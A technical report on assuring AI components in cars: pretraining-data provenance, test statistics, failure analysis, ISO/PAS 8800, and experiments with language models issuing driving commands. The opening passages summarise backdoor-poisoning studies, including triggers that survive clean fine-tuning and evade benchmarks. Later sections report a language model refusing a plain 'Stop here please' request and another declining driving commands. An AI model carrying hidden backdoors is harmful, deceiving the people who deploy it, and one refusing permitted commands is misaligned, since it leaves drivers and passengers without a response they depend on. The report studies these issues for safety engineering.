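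In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of a clean model on general benchmarks, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

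These were text models, and an encoder that turns images into numbers may behave differently. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) is closer to example A, as it concerns tampered vision encoders of the kind that developers widely share and reuse. In one illustrated case, a vision-language model built on such an encoder advised a driver to maintain speed when the backdoor was active. This single example doesn't establish a failure rate for a vehicle. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) concern driving models themselves. Their titles refer to reflections and graffiti, which cars encounter every day.

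Someone who wants to harm one company's robotaxis probably has easier ways than planting images on the web and waiting years for a product to include them. But an encoder that thousands of developers reuse is a more attractive target, and it may be that none of them notice a fault that appears only when its trigger is present. The experiments also matter for accidental faults, because they show that later training on clean data does not reliably erase what a model learned in pretraining. They do not show how often accidental faults survive or how serious they are.

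The vehicle maker should apply the detailed requirements of Clause 11, such as labelling rules and coverage checks, to the data it controls. It should still include the pretraining data as a possible cause of error in its safety analysis, and record what it could not investigate.

Deliberate poisoning starts as a security problem, when someone plants an image, and becomes a data problem once the image reaches the training set. Carmakers have a separate standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434. Unless the company explicitly assigns responsibility for poisoning, its safety team and its security team may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

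### What pretraining improves and fine-tuning can undo

The robotaxi company could avoid the problems with pretraining data by training a detector from scratch on footage it knows completely. This would cost more, and Hawkins notes that starting from an existing network greatly reduces the work of training. More importantly for safety, the new detector might be worse at recognising unusual sights.

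Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accept earlier findings that training from scratch can often match pretraining on standard measures. But they found that pretraining brought large gains elsewhere, including when some categories had few training examples and when the network had to recognise that an input was unlike its training data. Both cases matter for a robotaxi, because wheelchair users are rare in most street footage and the vehicle needs to detect unfamiliar inputs.

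Fine-tuning can remove part of this benefit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image network on ten datasets. Adjusting all the weights gave 2% higher accuracy on familiar kinds of image than training only the last layer, but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did better than either method.

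If the company in example A freezes the encoder, it keeps more of what the encoder learned from the web, which may help with rare sights, but it also keeps any fault in the encoder. Adjusting all the weights may weaken such a fault but can make the detector less reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

Language models present a similar problem. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data made them more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on deliberately harmful examples. A carmaker that fine-tunes a language model on phrases such as "move over to the right" should repeat any tests of what the model refuses to do, even if nothing in the new data concerns refusals.

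The two image studies used classification tasks, so they don't establish that a web-trained encoder helps a pedestrian detector in fog. The company can find out by training one detector starting from the encoder and another from scratch on the same footage, then comparing their miss rates for rare groups and conditions. If the pretrained version misses fewer wheelchair users, the company has a safety reason to accept data it cannot inspect, because rejecting the encoder to keep the records complete would put more people at risk of being hit.

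### What an integrator can do without the data

**Provenance records** document where a model and its data came from. The most basic is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights, which lets the vehicle maker confirm that it has the exact file the supplier released. The hash gives no protection if the supplier trained on bad data. A list of the websites that supplied the images would provide more information, but the pages may have changed since the supplier collected them.

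Regulators are becoming interested in such records. A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles is preparing a reference document for regulators and manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a draft catalogue from April 2026 listed 23 risks, including data poisoning, and the UK proposed adding poor management of AI supply chains. The site's later summary, *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks that affect the whole lifecycle. The group plans to submit a formal version of the document in June 2027.

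**Dataset summaries** describe the contents in general terms. The company might learn from a summary that 5% of the images show night scenes and 0.01% show wheelchairs. It could not work out from these figures how many images show wheelchairs at night, which matters for detecting a wheelchair user on an unlit road. Summaries are most useful for deciding what to test. If the supplier reports that nearly all its images came from North America and Europe, a company planning to operate in Jakarta can start by testing the model on scenes from that city.

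**Targeted tests** need no cooperation from the supplier. O'Brien gives a formula for combining their results:

λ_O = Σ λ(x) p_O(x)

Here λ(x) is the failure rate in context x, p_O(x) is the probability of x in the operating domain O, and λ_O is the overall failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people on foot and 10% of wheelchair users, who make up one in 1,000 of the pedestrians it encounters. The overall miss rate is about 0.11%. If the company extends its service to the streets around a hospital, where one pedestrian in 50 uses a wheelchair, the rate there rises to about 0.30%, although the detector has not changed. Testing each group separately lets the company predict this increase before it extends the service.

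The calculation works only for contexts that somebody thought to test. Wheelchair users are an obvious group to check, but a backdoor's trigger could be almost any pattern, and the company has no list of possible triggers to test. Tests could also give false reassurance if the encoder's pretraining data included the test images.

Retraining may reduce an inherited fault. If the company knows that the detector misses wheelchair users, it can add more of them to the street footage, train again and measure the improvement. It cannot measure whether retraining has reduced a fault it does not know about. The results from Souly and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues suggest that it should not assume success, since clean training weakened the fault slowly in one study and left it largely intact in the other. Replacing all of the encoder's weights removes the influence of the supplier's data,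 but also removes whatever robustness the encoder provided.

**Choosing another model** is often the simplest option early in a project. If a supplier publishes its dataset, the company can search it for wheelchair users, and an encoder trained on driving footage has a smaller, more relevant dataset to examine. KE:SAI's fully open driving model shows that such records can exist. However, a model with better records may perform worse, and published data can still contain undiscovered faults. The company would have to run the same tests on both models and, if the one with better records misses more pedestrians, decide whether those records justify the difference.

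## Testing and analysing a model built by someone else

An integrator that cannot inspect a model's training data has to learn more from testing the finished model and analysing how it could fail. Both need a measurable requirement, which the integrator has to derive from the harm the vehicle could cause.

### From missed stop signs to a tested model

Hawkins's stop-sign detector example for BSI shows how engineers get from a limit on missed signs to a tested model. They divide the permissible misses per 1,000 miles by the number of signs a car passes in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, a limit of one miss in 500 signs would give a probability of 1 in 500. The system architect then decides how many frames must show the sign before the car reacts, and the car's braking distance determines how early those frames must come. These steps lead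 to the 95% requirement for frames within 80 metres.

Hawkins gives no figures for the permissible misses, the number of signs or the frame rate, so a reader cannot check that 95% follows from them. The limit on false detections is also unclear, but it most likely means that the model may report a stop sign in up to 1% of frames that contain none. At ten frames per second, that would be one false sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software ignores signs that appear in a single frame.

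The engineers also have to show that a model with the required mean average precision of 0.90 meets the original requirements, because a model could reach that score by offsetting extra misses with fewer false detections. In the example, the developers train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false detections.

People who took no part in development then collect the images for the final test, including combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The testers also add artificial haze until the model fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, though the developers would still need to relate that level to visibility on a real road. The test results complete the assurance argument, which links the permissible misses to the score of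 0.90, and that score to the evidence that the model achieves it.

The table shows what changes for the pedestrian detector in example A, with its pretrained encoder.

| Step | Stop-sign detector | Pedestrian detector in example A |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving the requirements | From hazards, braking distance and frame rate | The same, since the encoder's origin makes no difference |
| Choosing test conditions | From the ODD and known weaknesses of the network | Also from the encoder's weaknesses, which the supplier may not have recorded |
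| Choosing a model | Developers compare candidates they trained | Developers can compare encoders but cannot change how the suppliers trained them |
| Collecting test images | Separate from the development data | Also separate from the web images |
| Checking for unintended behaviour | Mostly responses to road scenes | Also responses learned from unrelated images |
| Completing the argument | Evidence for every part | No evidence about the pretraining data |

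Keeping the test images separate from the web images matters most for the statistics, which assume that every test is a fair sample of what the detector will encounter.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a detector fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The robotaxi company needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 475,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

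Suppose the company runs 300,000 trials on public images without a failure, then learns that a fifth of the images were in the encoder's pretraining data. The encoder may handle those images better than new ones, so the company discards them. The remaining 240,000 trials give a bound of 3/240,000, or 1.25 in 100,000. The detector hasn't changed, but the company now needs successful trials on 60,000 new images to support its claim.

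In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) compared a set of medical test images with a public collection of web images that developers may have used for pretraining. One image-comparison model found very close matches for 19.8% of the test images, but another found them for only 4.2%. Xu treats the matches as a sign of shared sources and does not conclude that each image is a duplicate. An integrator could get very different results depending on which comparison model it uses, and it cannot search at all without access to the web images.

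*MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination significantly inflated scores, especially for larger models. Those experiments concern language models, which can memorise an answer. An encoder that saw a street photograph without pedestrian labels may gain less. The company can avoid most of the problem by filming its test footage after the encoder's release and keeping that footage away from its own developers.

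### Why video frames are not independent trials

At ten frames per second, the company could film 300,000 frames in a little over eight hours. But if each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames contain only 6,000 encounters. The detector may miss someone in a dark coat in all 50 frames for the same reason, so each encounter counts as one trial. The bound is then 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. Reaching 1 in 100,000 would take more than 400 hours of footage with a pedestrian always in view.

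In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested lidar-based car detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, against limits on the share of wrong detections. When they treated each frame as independent, 168 of 240 results showed whether the detector met the limit, but only five did when they treated each whole recording as the independent unit. By their formula, showing that a detector meets a 1% limit takes nearly 370 recordings without a wrong detection, and their nuScenes test set had 67.

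A result from one set of conditions may not hold in another. Patel and Jung had a system discard detections whose uncertainty was above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off in clear weather and used the same one in rain. In one comparison, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separated correct from wrong detections improved slightly, so it did not reveal this increase. The clear and rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

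They also found that cut-offs that met the 1% limit after such a change discarded at least 71% of correct detections. These comparisons counted frames, so the statistical guarantee is weak. The results still show that a limit on false detections is not enough, because a robotaxi could meet it by ignoring most of the cars it had correctly detected.

### Analysing failures without separate parts

Engineers test a model to measure how often it fails, and use safety analysis to look for the causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part of a system and list how it could fail, why, and what would happen to the vehicle. They often score the severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start with a hazard and work back to its causes. They connect causes with "or"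 if any one is sufficient and with "and" if they must occur together.

Both methods work best when each part of the system has its own job. In a conventional driving system, one program detects the pedestrian, another predicts where she will walk and a third plans the path, so engineers can ask what happens if the prediction is late. An end-to-end model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo does all of this in one network. In a fault tree, that network becomes a single box labelled "unsafe path", which doesn't show the cause. Road tests don't show it either because, as *SSP* (2026) points out, a collision rate cannot show whether the failure began with an overlooked object, a misjudged risk or an unsuitable action.

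In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers FMEA and FTA unsuitable for AI systems. These methods come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. A neural network's failures are systematic, because they come from its design and data. For example, the detector in example A could miss a wheelchair because it never learned to recognise one, rather than because a part wore out.

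Fault trees can still help at the vehicle level, where the detector is one of several parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Werling, Faller and colleagues, recommends them for early estimates. For detailed work, the framework uses Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. A fault tree usually treats detection as a success or a failure, but a late detection may still let the car slow down enough to prevent a serious injury. Bayesian networks also better handle shared causes, such as heavy rain, which shortens the camera's range and lengthens the braking distance.

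### HySAFE-AI

In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) try to adapt conventional FMEA and fault tree analysis to end-to-end driving models. They divide the model into its internal blocks, such as the encoder that compresses camera images and the planner that produces the path. They then match FMEA guide words to AI failures. "Incorrect value", for example, can mean hallucination, such as detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. They also give the fault tree separate branches for errors in the internal representations and in predictions of how the scene will change.

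The case study uses a reference design that combines parts of two published driving models, GenAD and GAIA-2. It lists eight failure modes, with risk priority numbers from 80 to 252. One of the two highest is for phantom obstacles caused by quantisation, which means storing the network's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a vehicle's computer. This failure mode scores 9 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which multiply to 252.

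Pitale and colleagues then add a monitor for unfamiliar or uncertain outputs, a rule-based check that rejects physically unsafe paths, and a component that selects a path that passes both. The detection score for phantom obstacles falls from 4 to 1, and the total falls to 63. In the revised fault tree, some accidents that a single failure could have caused now require two or more failures.

This analysis is useful for deciding where to put tests and safeguards, but it does not show that the risk fell by three quarters. The scores are expert judgements, and the case study does not measure how many phantom obstacles the monitor catches. All eight detection scores fall to 1, the best possible, while the severity and occurrence scores stay the same. That makes little sense for measures such as training the network to tolerate quantisation, which should make errors rarer rather than easier to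 detect. The monitor may also struggle with the same unfamiliar scenes as the model, in which case the fault tree would wrongly show their failures as independent.

Pitale and colleagues describe the analysis as partial and acknowledge that the extra components could slow the system down. Their method also requires access to the model's architecture. The robotaxi company in example A has this access for its open-weight encoder, but the carmaker in example B lacks it for the closed language model and has to analyse that model as a single component.

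### Where the model's target comes from

To test and analyse the model in these ways, the integrator must know how reliable it has to be. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 takes such targets for granted, and they describe the framework that BMW used for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. With driver assistance up to level 2, the driver can correct most errors, so a company can set a modest target for the vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and test it on the road. From level 3 upwards, the company needs much stricter targets for each component, and Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on how to derive them.

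Their own derivation, with illustrative numbers, starts from a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The company allows one death in a billion hours from this scenario, so the permitted probability of failing to react is:

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

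Werling and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating a rate of one failure in two million encounters would take about two million trials without a failure. Their figure is based on an average estimate of the failure rate, and a 95% upper bound would take six million trials.

The task becomes manageable with three sensor channels (radar, camera and lidar) if the system brakes when at least two detect the obstacle. Suppose the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 test encounters. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the system fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the company instead tested the system as a whole, without using its internal structure, it would need about 100,000 trials without a failure to reach the same estimate. The estimate is still 22 times the permitted probability. To meet the limit, three equally good channels would each have to miss no more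 than about one obstacle in 2,450. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from component targets of this kind.

The target can also change as the design develops. In the same example, a later simulation gives a rate of severe injuries well above the limit for the whole system. The engineers respond by capping how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. The vehicle's overall limit is also a choice, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists possible sources for it under ISO 21448, including accident statistics for the intended market and the criteria for comparable existing systems.

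### Whether a general-purpose model makes this harder

These calculations, including the target for the robotaxi company's pedestrian detector, don't depend on who trained the encoder. The difficulty begins when the company claims that several channels fail independently. BMW's framework calls for training the channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Suppose instead that two of the three channels use the same pretrained encoder, each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and they share a tenth of those misses. They then miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, 200 times the permitted probability, however good the third channel is.

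An end-to-end model has no separate detector to which engineers could assign a target. Unless an independent system checks its output, the model has to meet the target for the whole vehicle, and the company again needs millions of trials for each dangerous scenario.

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of a general-purpose language model is intractable without defined operating conditions, because the model has too many possible applications. She recommends assessing each intended use separately. In example B, the carmaker would set a target for choosing the wrong lane change, not for the language model in general. The carmaker would need to know how often drivers give ambiguous instructions and how often they would notice a mistake, neither of which a supplier's benchmark scores measure.

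### What tests and development records can each miss

The National Academies note that formal proofs do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to verify these networks mainly by testing. Much of this testing needs no help from the supplier. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models including Alpamayo 1.5 on images with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. An integrator can do the same with any model it can run.

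However, a model can pass tests by relying on a shortcut. The National Academies give the example of an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on pavements and crossings, and miss someone standing on a motorway. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that overall scores can hide shortcuts in driving models and that a model's written explanations may conceal how it chose an action. Engineers can look for shortcuts by changing the background of test images, but they will find only the shortcuts they think to test for.

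Records of the development process would help here. If they showed that almost every pedestrian in the training data was on a pavement, the company would know to test the model with pedestrians on motorways. But good records do not prove that the model behaves well. Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. A supplier could therefore follow every procedure and still produce a model like the bear classifier.

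| Failure | Behavioural tests | Evidence about development |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent misses in ordinary conditions | Find it quickly | May not reveal it |
| Misses in a rare group that nobody tested | Find it only by luck | Can reveal a shortage of training examples |
| A fault with a hidden trigger | Unlikely to find it without the trigger | May reveal an untrustworthy data source |
| Errors introduced by quantisation | Find them if the tests use the version in the vehicle | Show that quantisation took place, but not its effect |
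| Test images that were also in the pretraining data | Give results that look too good | Reveal the overlap if the supplier kept a list |
| Two networks that miss the same people | Need very many trials if the misses are rare | Can reveal shared data or weights |

The claim about how often the detector misses people should rest on tests, because no development record can establish a miss rate. Development evidence matters most for two assumptions behind the calculation: that the test images are new to the model and that separate channels fail independently.

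An integrator with little bargaining power could ask the supplier only to compare the test images with the pretraining data and to say which other models used the same data or weights. The supplier could do both without releasing any training images. The comparison would have to catch cropped and resized copies as well as exact ones. Xu's two very different figures suggest that the integrator should also ask how the supplier searched for copies.

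## Language models that turn speech into vehicle commands

The carmaker in example B must also decide what counts as a correct reply from its online language model, because a driver who says "I'm running late" hasn't named a manoeuvre. A pedestrian detector doesn't raise this problem, because a person is either in the frame or not. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing it under the heading of value alignment.

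### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, defines value alignment as an AI system's behaviour fitting human values and "the expected human intent of the system". The definition does not specify whose intent counts. In example B, the driver wants the car to move over, the carmaker wants it to do so only if the lane is free, and the supplier may not want its model controlling a car at all.

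Feakins and colleagues take five methods for achieving alignment from the document. The table applies them to a carmaker that uses a closed model.

| Method | What it involves | Can the carmaker do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Trying to provoke wrong or harmful replies | Yes, for commands to its own vehicle |
| Ethical framework | Arguing that the system's effects on people are acceptable | Yes for the vehicle function, but not for how the supplier trained the model |
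| Value specification | Writing down how the model should behave, usually in instructions sent with each request | Yes, but the model may not follow them |
| Reward modelling | Training the model further with feedback on its replies | Only if the supplier offers this as a service |
| Robustness testing | Checking a well-defined task under varied wording and noise | Yes, and again whenever the supplier changes the model |

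Instructions to the model are a weak safeguard alone. Feakins and colleagues cite a comparison with a fox guarding the henhouse, because the model that might misbehave also has to apply the rules.

### The Talk2Drive experiment

Cui, Ma and colleagues, a team led by Purdue University, developed Talk2Drive and describe it in *LLM4AD* (2024). Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns the driver's words into text. The software adds facts such as the speed limit and the distance to the car ahead, then sends everything to a language model in the cloud. The model returns a few lines of code that change settings such as the target speed, and conventional software on board drives the car. Before running the code, the car checks that the format is valid and the values are safe. It would block a speed above the limit, for example, or a move to the left from the leftmost lane.

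Feakins and colleagues ran the public code with minor changes, on a computer rather than in a moving car. In their tests, the model's reply selected a script such as "stop" or "change lane left". They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, the code's default, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each model, a speaker read the same 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. The researchers recorded response times and how often each model chose the same script as a simple set of keyword rules.

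| Model | Mean response time | Worst response time | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s, without speech recognition | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 (63%) |

All of these times except Gemini's mean include speech recognition, which took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean time and almost 1.5 kilometres in Gemini's longest. Gemini was slow because it generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave up on a larger Gemini model because it took too long to respond.

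Some errors began with the speech recogniser. In one run, Whisper transcribed an English request about leaving a car park as a Welsh sentence, and GPT-5.2 still picked the expected script. In another, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude selected a lane change to the left. The second case is more worrying because the system chose a manoeuvre without a transcribed command.

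When the speaker said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, returned a message that it could not assist with the request. The other three models selected the stop script.

### What 30 commands can show

The agreement rates measure how often a model chose the same script as the keyword rules, not how often it chose correctly. The rules turn "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left, and all four models got credit for choosing the same script. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rules move the car to the right. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counted as a disagreement although it may be the more cautious response.

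Drivers also seem to dislike keyword rules. Cui and colleagues had seven drivers try Talk2Drive and a keyword system without knowing which one they were using. The drivers took control 56% to 100% less often with Talk2Drive, depending on the setting and how directly they phrased their requests. When a model's command differs from the one keyword rules would produce, the model's command may therefore be closer to what the driver wanted.

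The experiment also cannot rank the models. With 30 commands, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 (about 51% to 85%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 37% to 75%) overlap. Each model also received its own live recording, and the average word error rate ranged from 9% in Gemini's run to 17% in GPT-5.2's. The worst response times are uncertain too. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, up to about 10% of commands could take longer than the slowest of the 30.

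Feakins and colleagues claim that these failures can occur, not that they are common, and one refusal is enough to support that. All four models were general-purpose models with no training for this task, and their suppliers have since released more capable successors. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let newer models steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45% of the way. The result shows a great improvement in ability, but Astra took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to cover about 135 metres, an average of 1.5 km/h, so the test provides little evidence about driving at normal speeds.

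### An incomplete safety argument

Feakins and colleagues use their results to test a safety argument for a language model that controls part of a vehicle. They focus on the hazard of delayed steering and divide it into delay from misalignment and delay from latency, the system's response time.

To deal with misalignment, the integrator has to choose a suitable model, evaluate it and add guardrails. When choosing a model, the integrator has to consider both the supplier's general tests and its own tests in context, an approach Feakins and colleagues regard as largely untried. They mark the evaluation branch as incomplete because the models kept making errors, so an integrator would need to fine-tune a model for the task before relying on it. The branch for a safety monitor is also incomplete because it is unclear how such a monitor would work.

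The latency part of the argument requires adequate computing hardware, a fast enough model, and continuous testing and monitoring. It is also incomplete, because most of the measured times were too long for safe steering. To complete it, a carmaker would have to set a deadline for each type of command. Cui and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.8 seconds for the language model in their trials. They consider this acceptable for a request to drive more conservatively but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking.

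Delayed steering is also too narrow a hazard to cover what happened in the experiment. The lane change that Claude selected from an empty transcript was wrong regardless of any delay, and the refusal concerned stopping rather than steering. A carmaker that adopted this argument would need to add branches for a wrong manoeuvre and for a failure to stop.

### Who would have to fix a refusal

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal of "Stop here please" as an alignment problem. The refusal could also be classified as a performance limit or an integration error, and the classification affects who has to act.

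**An alignment fault** originates in training. Suppliers train models to decline risky requests, and some models then also decline harmless or necessary ones, which researchers call over-refusal. The supplier would have to change the training to correct this, while the carmaker could only reword its instructions to the model or choose another one.

The supplier might not consider it a fault when a model refuses to operate a car. The refusal may be intended, even though the carmaker needs the model to comply. Newer models can also refuse. Before the DrivingBench test, GPT-6 Astra responded that it was ready and then declined to issue driving commands to a real car, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, a Chinese news report.

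**A performance limit** comes under ISO 21448. On this reading, the specification correctly requires the car to respond when someone asks it to stop, but the system doesn't do so reliably enough. The carmaker would have to set a maximum failure rate and test many ways of asking. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop request in 10,000 fails, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, all on the version of the model that customers will use.

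**An integration error** means the carmaker should not have made stopping depend on a language model's reply. A format check like the one in Talk2Drive would reject a refusal because it isn't valid code, which prevents a strange manoeuvre but doesn't stop the car. The carmaker can fix this without the supplier. The keyword rules that mishandled "Please speed up" responded correctly to "Stop here please", so the car could act on plain stop requests directly and send only vaguer ones to the model. In example B the driver can also brake, but a passenger in a driverless robotaxi may have no brake pedal.

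In February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 in China asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights, and it turned off the headlights too. When the driver asked for them back on, the assistant replied that the operation could not be completed, and the car hit a barrier, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The company responded by restricting the voice command, so that drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). This update prevents the first mistake whatever software caused it, but it does not explain why the car failed to turn the headlights back on, which was the failure most like a refusal.

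Treating the problem as one of integration is most useful for a carmaker with a closed model, because the carmaker can make the resulting changes itself. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark of 202 scenarios in which language models authorise spoken commands, supports this approach, concluding that commands from the model must pass independent checks on permissions and vehicle state before the car acts on them. But keyword rules would miss a passenger who says "I think I'm going to be sick", so the carmaker would still need the supplier to reduce refusals of less direct requests.

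### Whether smaller models solve the latency problem

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, but they do not rule out smaller or more efficient ones. Several results from 2026 are relevant to this conclusion.

The closest system to example B is a voice assistant for the engineers who supervise a driverless racing car. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (Henel, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, was fine-tuned to sort spoken requests into 17 classes. One class is for requests outside the system's scope, so the software can recognise a refusal and respond in a planned way. Running on a laptop, the model classified 97.6% of test commands correctly and took 1.39 seconds on average. Online models from OpenAI took 3.4 to 21 seconds and classified 58% to 86% correctly.

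This comparison favours the local model. The online models had no fine-tuning and took a different, smaller test. GPT-4 wrote much of the local model's data as paraphrases, so the test phrases may closely resemble the training phrases. The 1.39 seconds also leaves out speech recognition. If that took as long as in the Talk2Drive experiment, the total would be 2.6 to 3.0 seconds, which is slower than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Waiting for the operator to confirm each command adds more time.

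Running a model locally saves the most time when its replies are short. *TALSC* (2026) compared a local vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to an online one with 72 billion. The local model had a shorter fixed delay (about 0.12 seconds against 0.93) but took longer per token of its reply (66 milliseconds against 50). By these figures, the local model loses its advantage once a reply exceeds about 50 tokens. A command such as "change lane right" is far shorter than that, but a written chain of reasoning can easily be longer.

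Models that drive from camera images, including some that reason, have become much faster. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the response time of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model with 10 billion parameters, from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a workstation processor. NVIDIA's smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge responds in less than 200 milliseconds on an in-vehicle computer. These results show that reasoning models are not always too slow for cars, though neither model was tested on spoken commands.

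Other models remain slow on vehicle hardware. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reduced the time for one driving model on NVIDIA's Orin computer from 1.7 to 0.9 seconds, but another still took 3.7 seconds. A smaller language model also does not guarantee a faster system. *Commit2Drive* (2026) timed two driving models on the same processor and measured 246 milliseconds per step for the one built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and 251 milliseconds for the one built on a language model with 7 billion.

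Laboratory timings can also understate how long a model takes in a vehicle. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested driving models on a full-size vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera image to finished plan. One model needed 1.03 seconds for its own calculations but 1.50 seconds including image processing and the wait for the next frame. The two models that missed the deadline completed none of their ten trips on a 143-metre route, while the three that met it completed 14 of 15. One of the two missed it by only four milliseconds, so lateness cannot explain all the failures. Fine-tuning did not make the models faster, and it made one 13% slower.

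The 2026 results show that delays of several seconds can now be avoided, but most of these figures are averages or medians, and a safety argument needs a limit on the slowest responses. A carmaker would have to measure those in its own vehicle, from the end of the spoken request to the start of the manoeuvre.

The design of the car also affects how much delay it can tolerate. In simulation, Huang and colleagues froze a model's camera images for up to three seconds but kept updating the car's speed and position, and collisions stayed close to the normal rate. When the car instead repeated an old command because the next one was late, one leading model collided on 80% to 90% of routes. The carmaker in example B could therefore have the language model set only a goal, such as moving to the right-hand lane, and let the on-board software decide from current sensor data when the lane is clear.

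## Run-time limits, monitoring and model updates

If on-board software decides when a lane is clear, a wrong reply from the language model in example B can send the car into the wrong lane, but it cannot steer the car into another vehicle unless that software is also wrong. Such safeguards are especially useful around a pretrained model because an integrator can build and test them without the supplier's help.

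### Safeguards around the model

A checker examines each model output and blocks unsafe ones. The integrator develops it separately from the model, usually as simple rules that engineers can verify by conventional methods. When the checker blocks an output, or no output arrives, a fallback controller takes over and keeps the car in its lane, slows it down or stops it. The integrator can also limit the model to certain commands, for instance six named manoeuvres, and add redundancy, such as a lidar to detect pedestrians alongside the camera. A monitor can check for inputs unlike the training data so that the car drives more cautiously when they occur. Annex G of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, whose contents list ISO has made public, offers guidance on redundancy, unfamiliar data and monitoring of the environment.

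Abbaspour and colleagues combine several of these measures in example requirements for a hands-off driving system. The car uses satellite position, camera and radar to confirm that it is on a permitted road, and calculates a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, it could travel about eight metres before responding in this way to a change in conditions. If one sensor sends no valid data for 200 milliseconds, the software relies more on the others, and it limits the car's speed if confidence then stays below 0.75.

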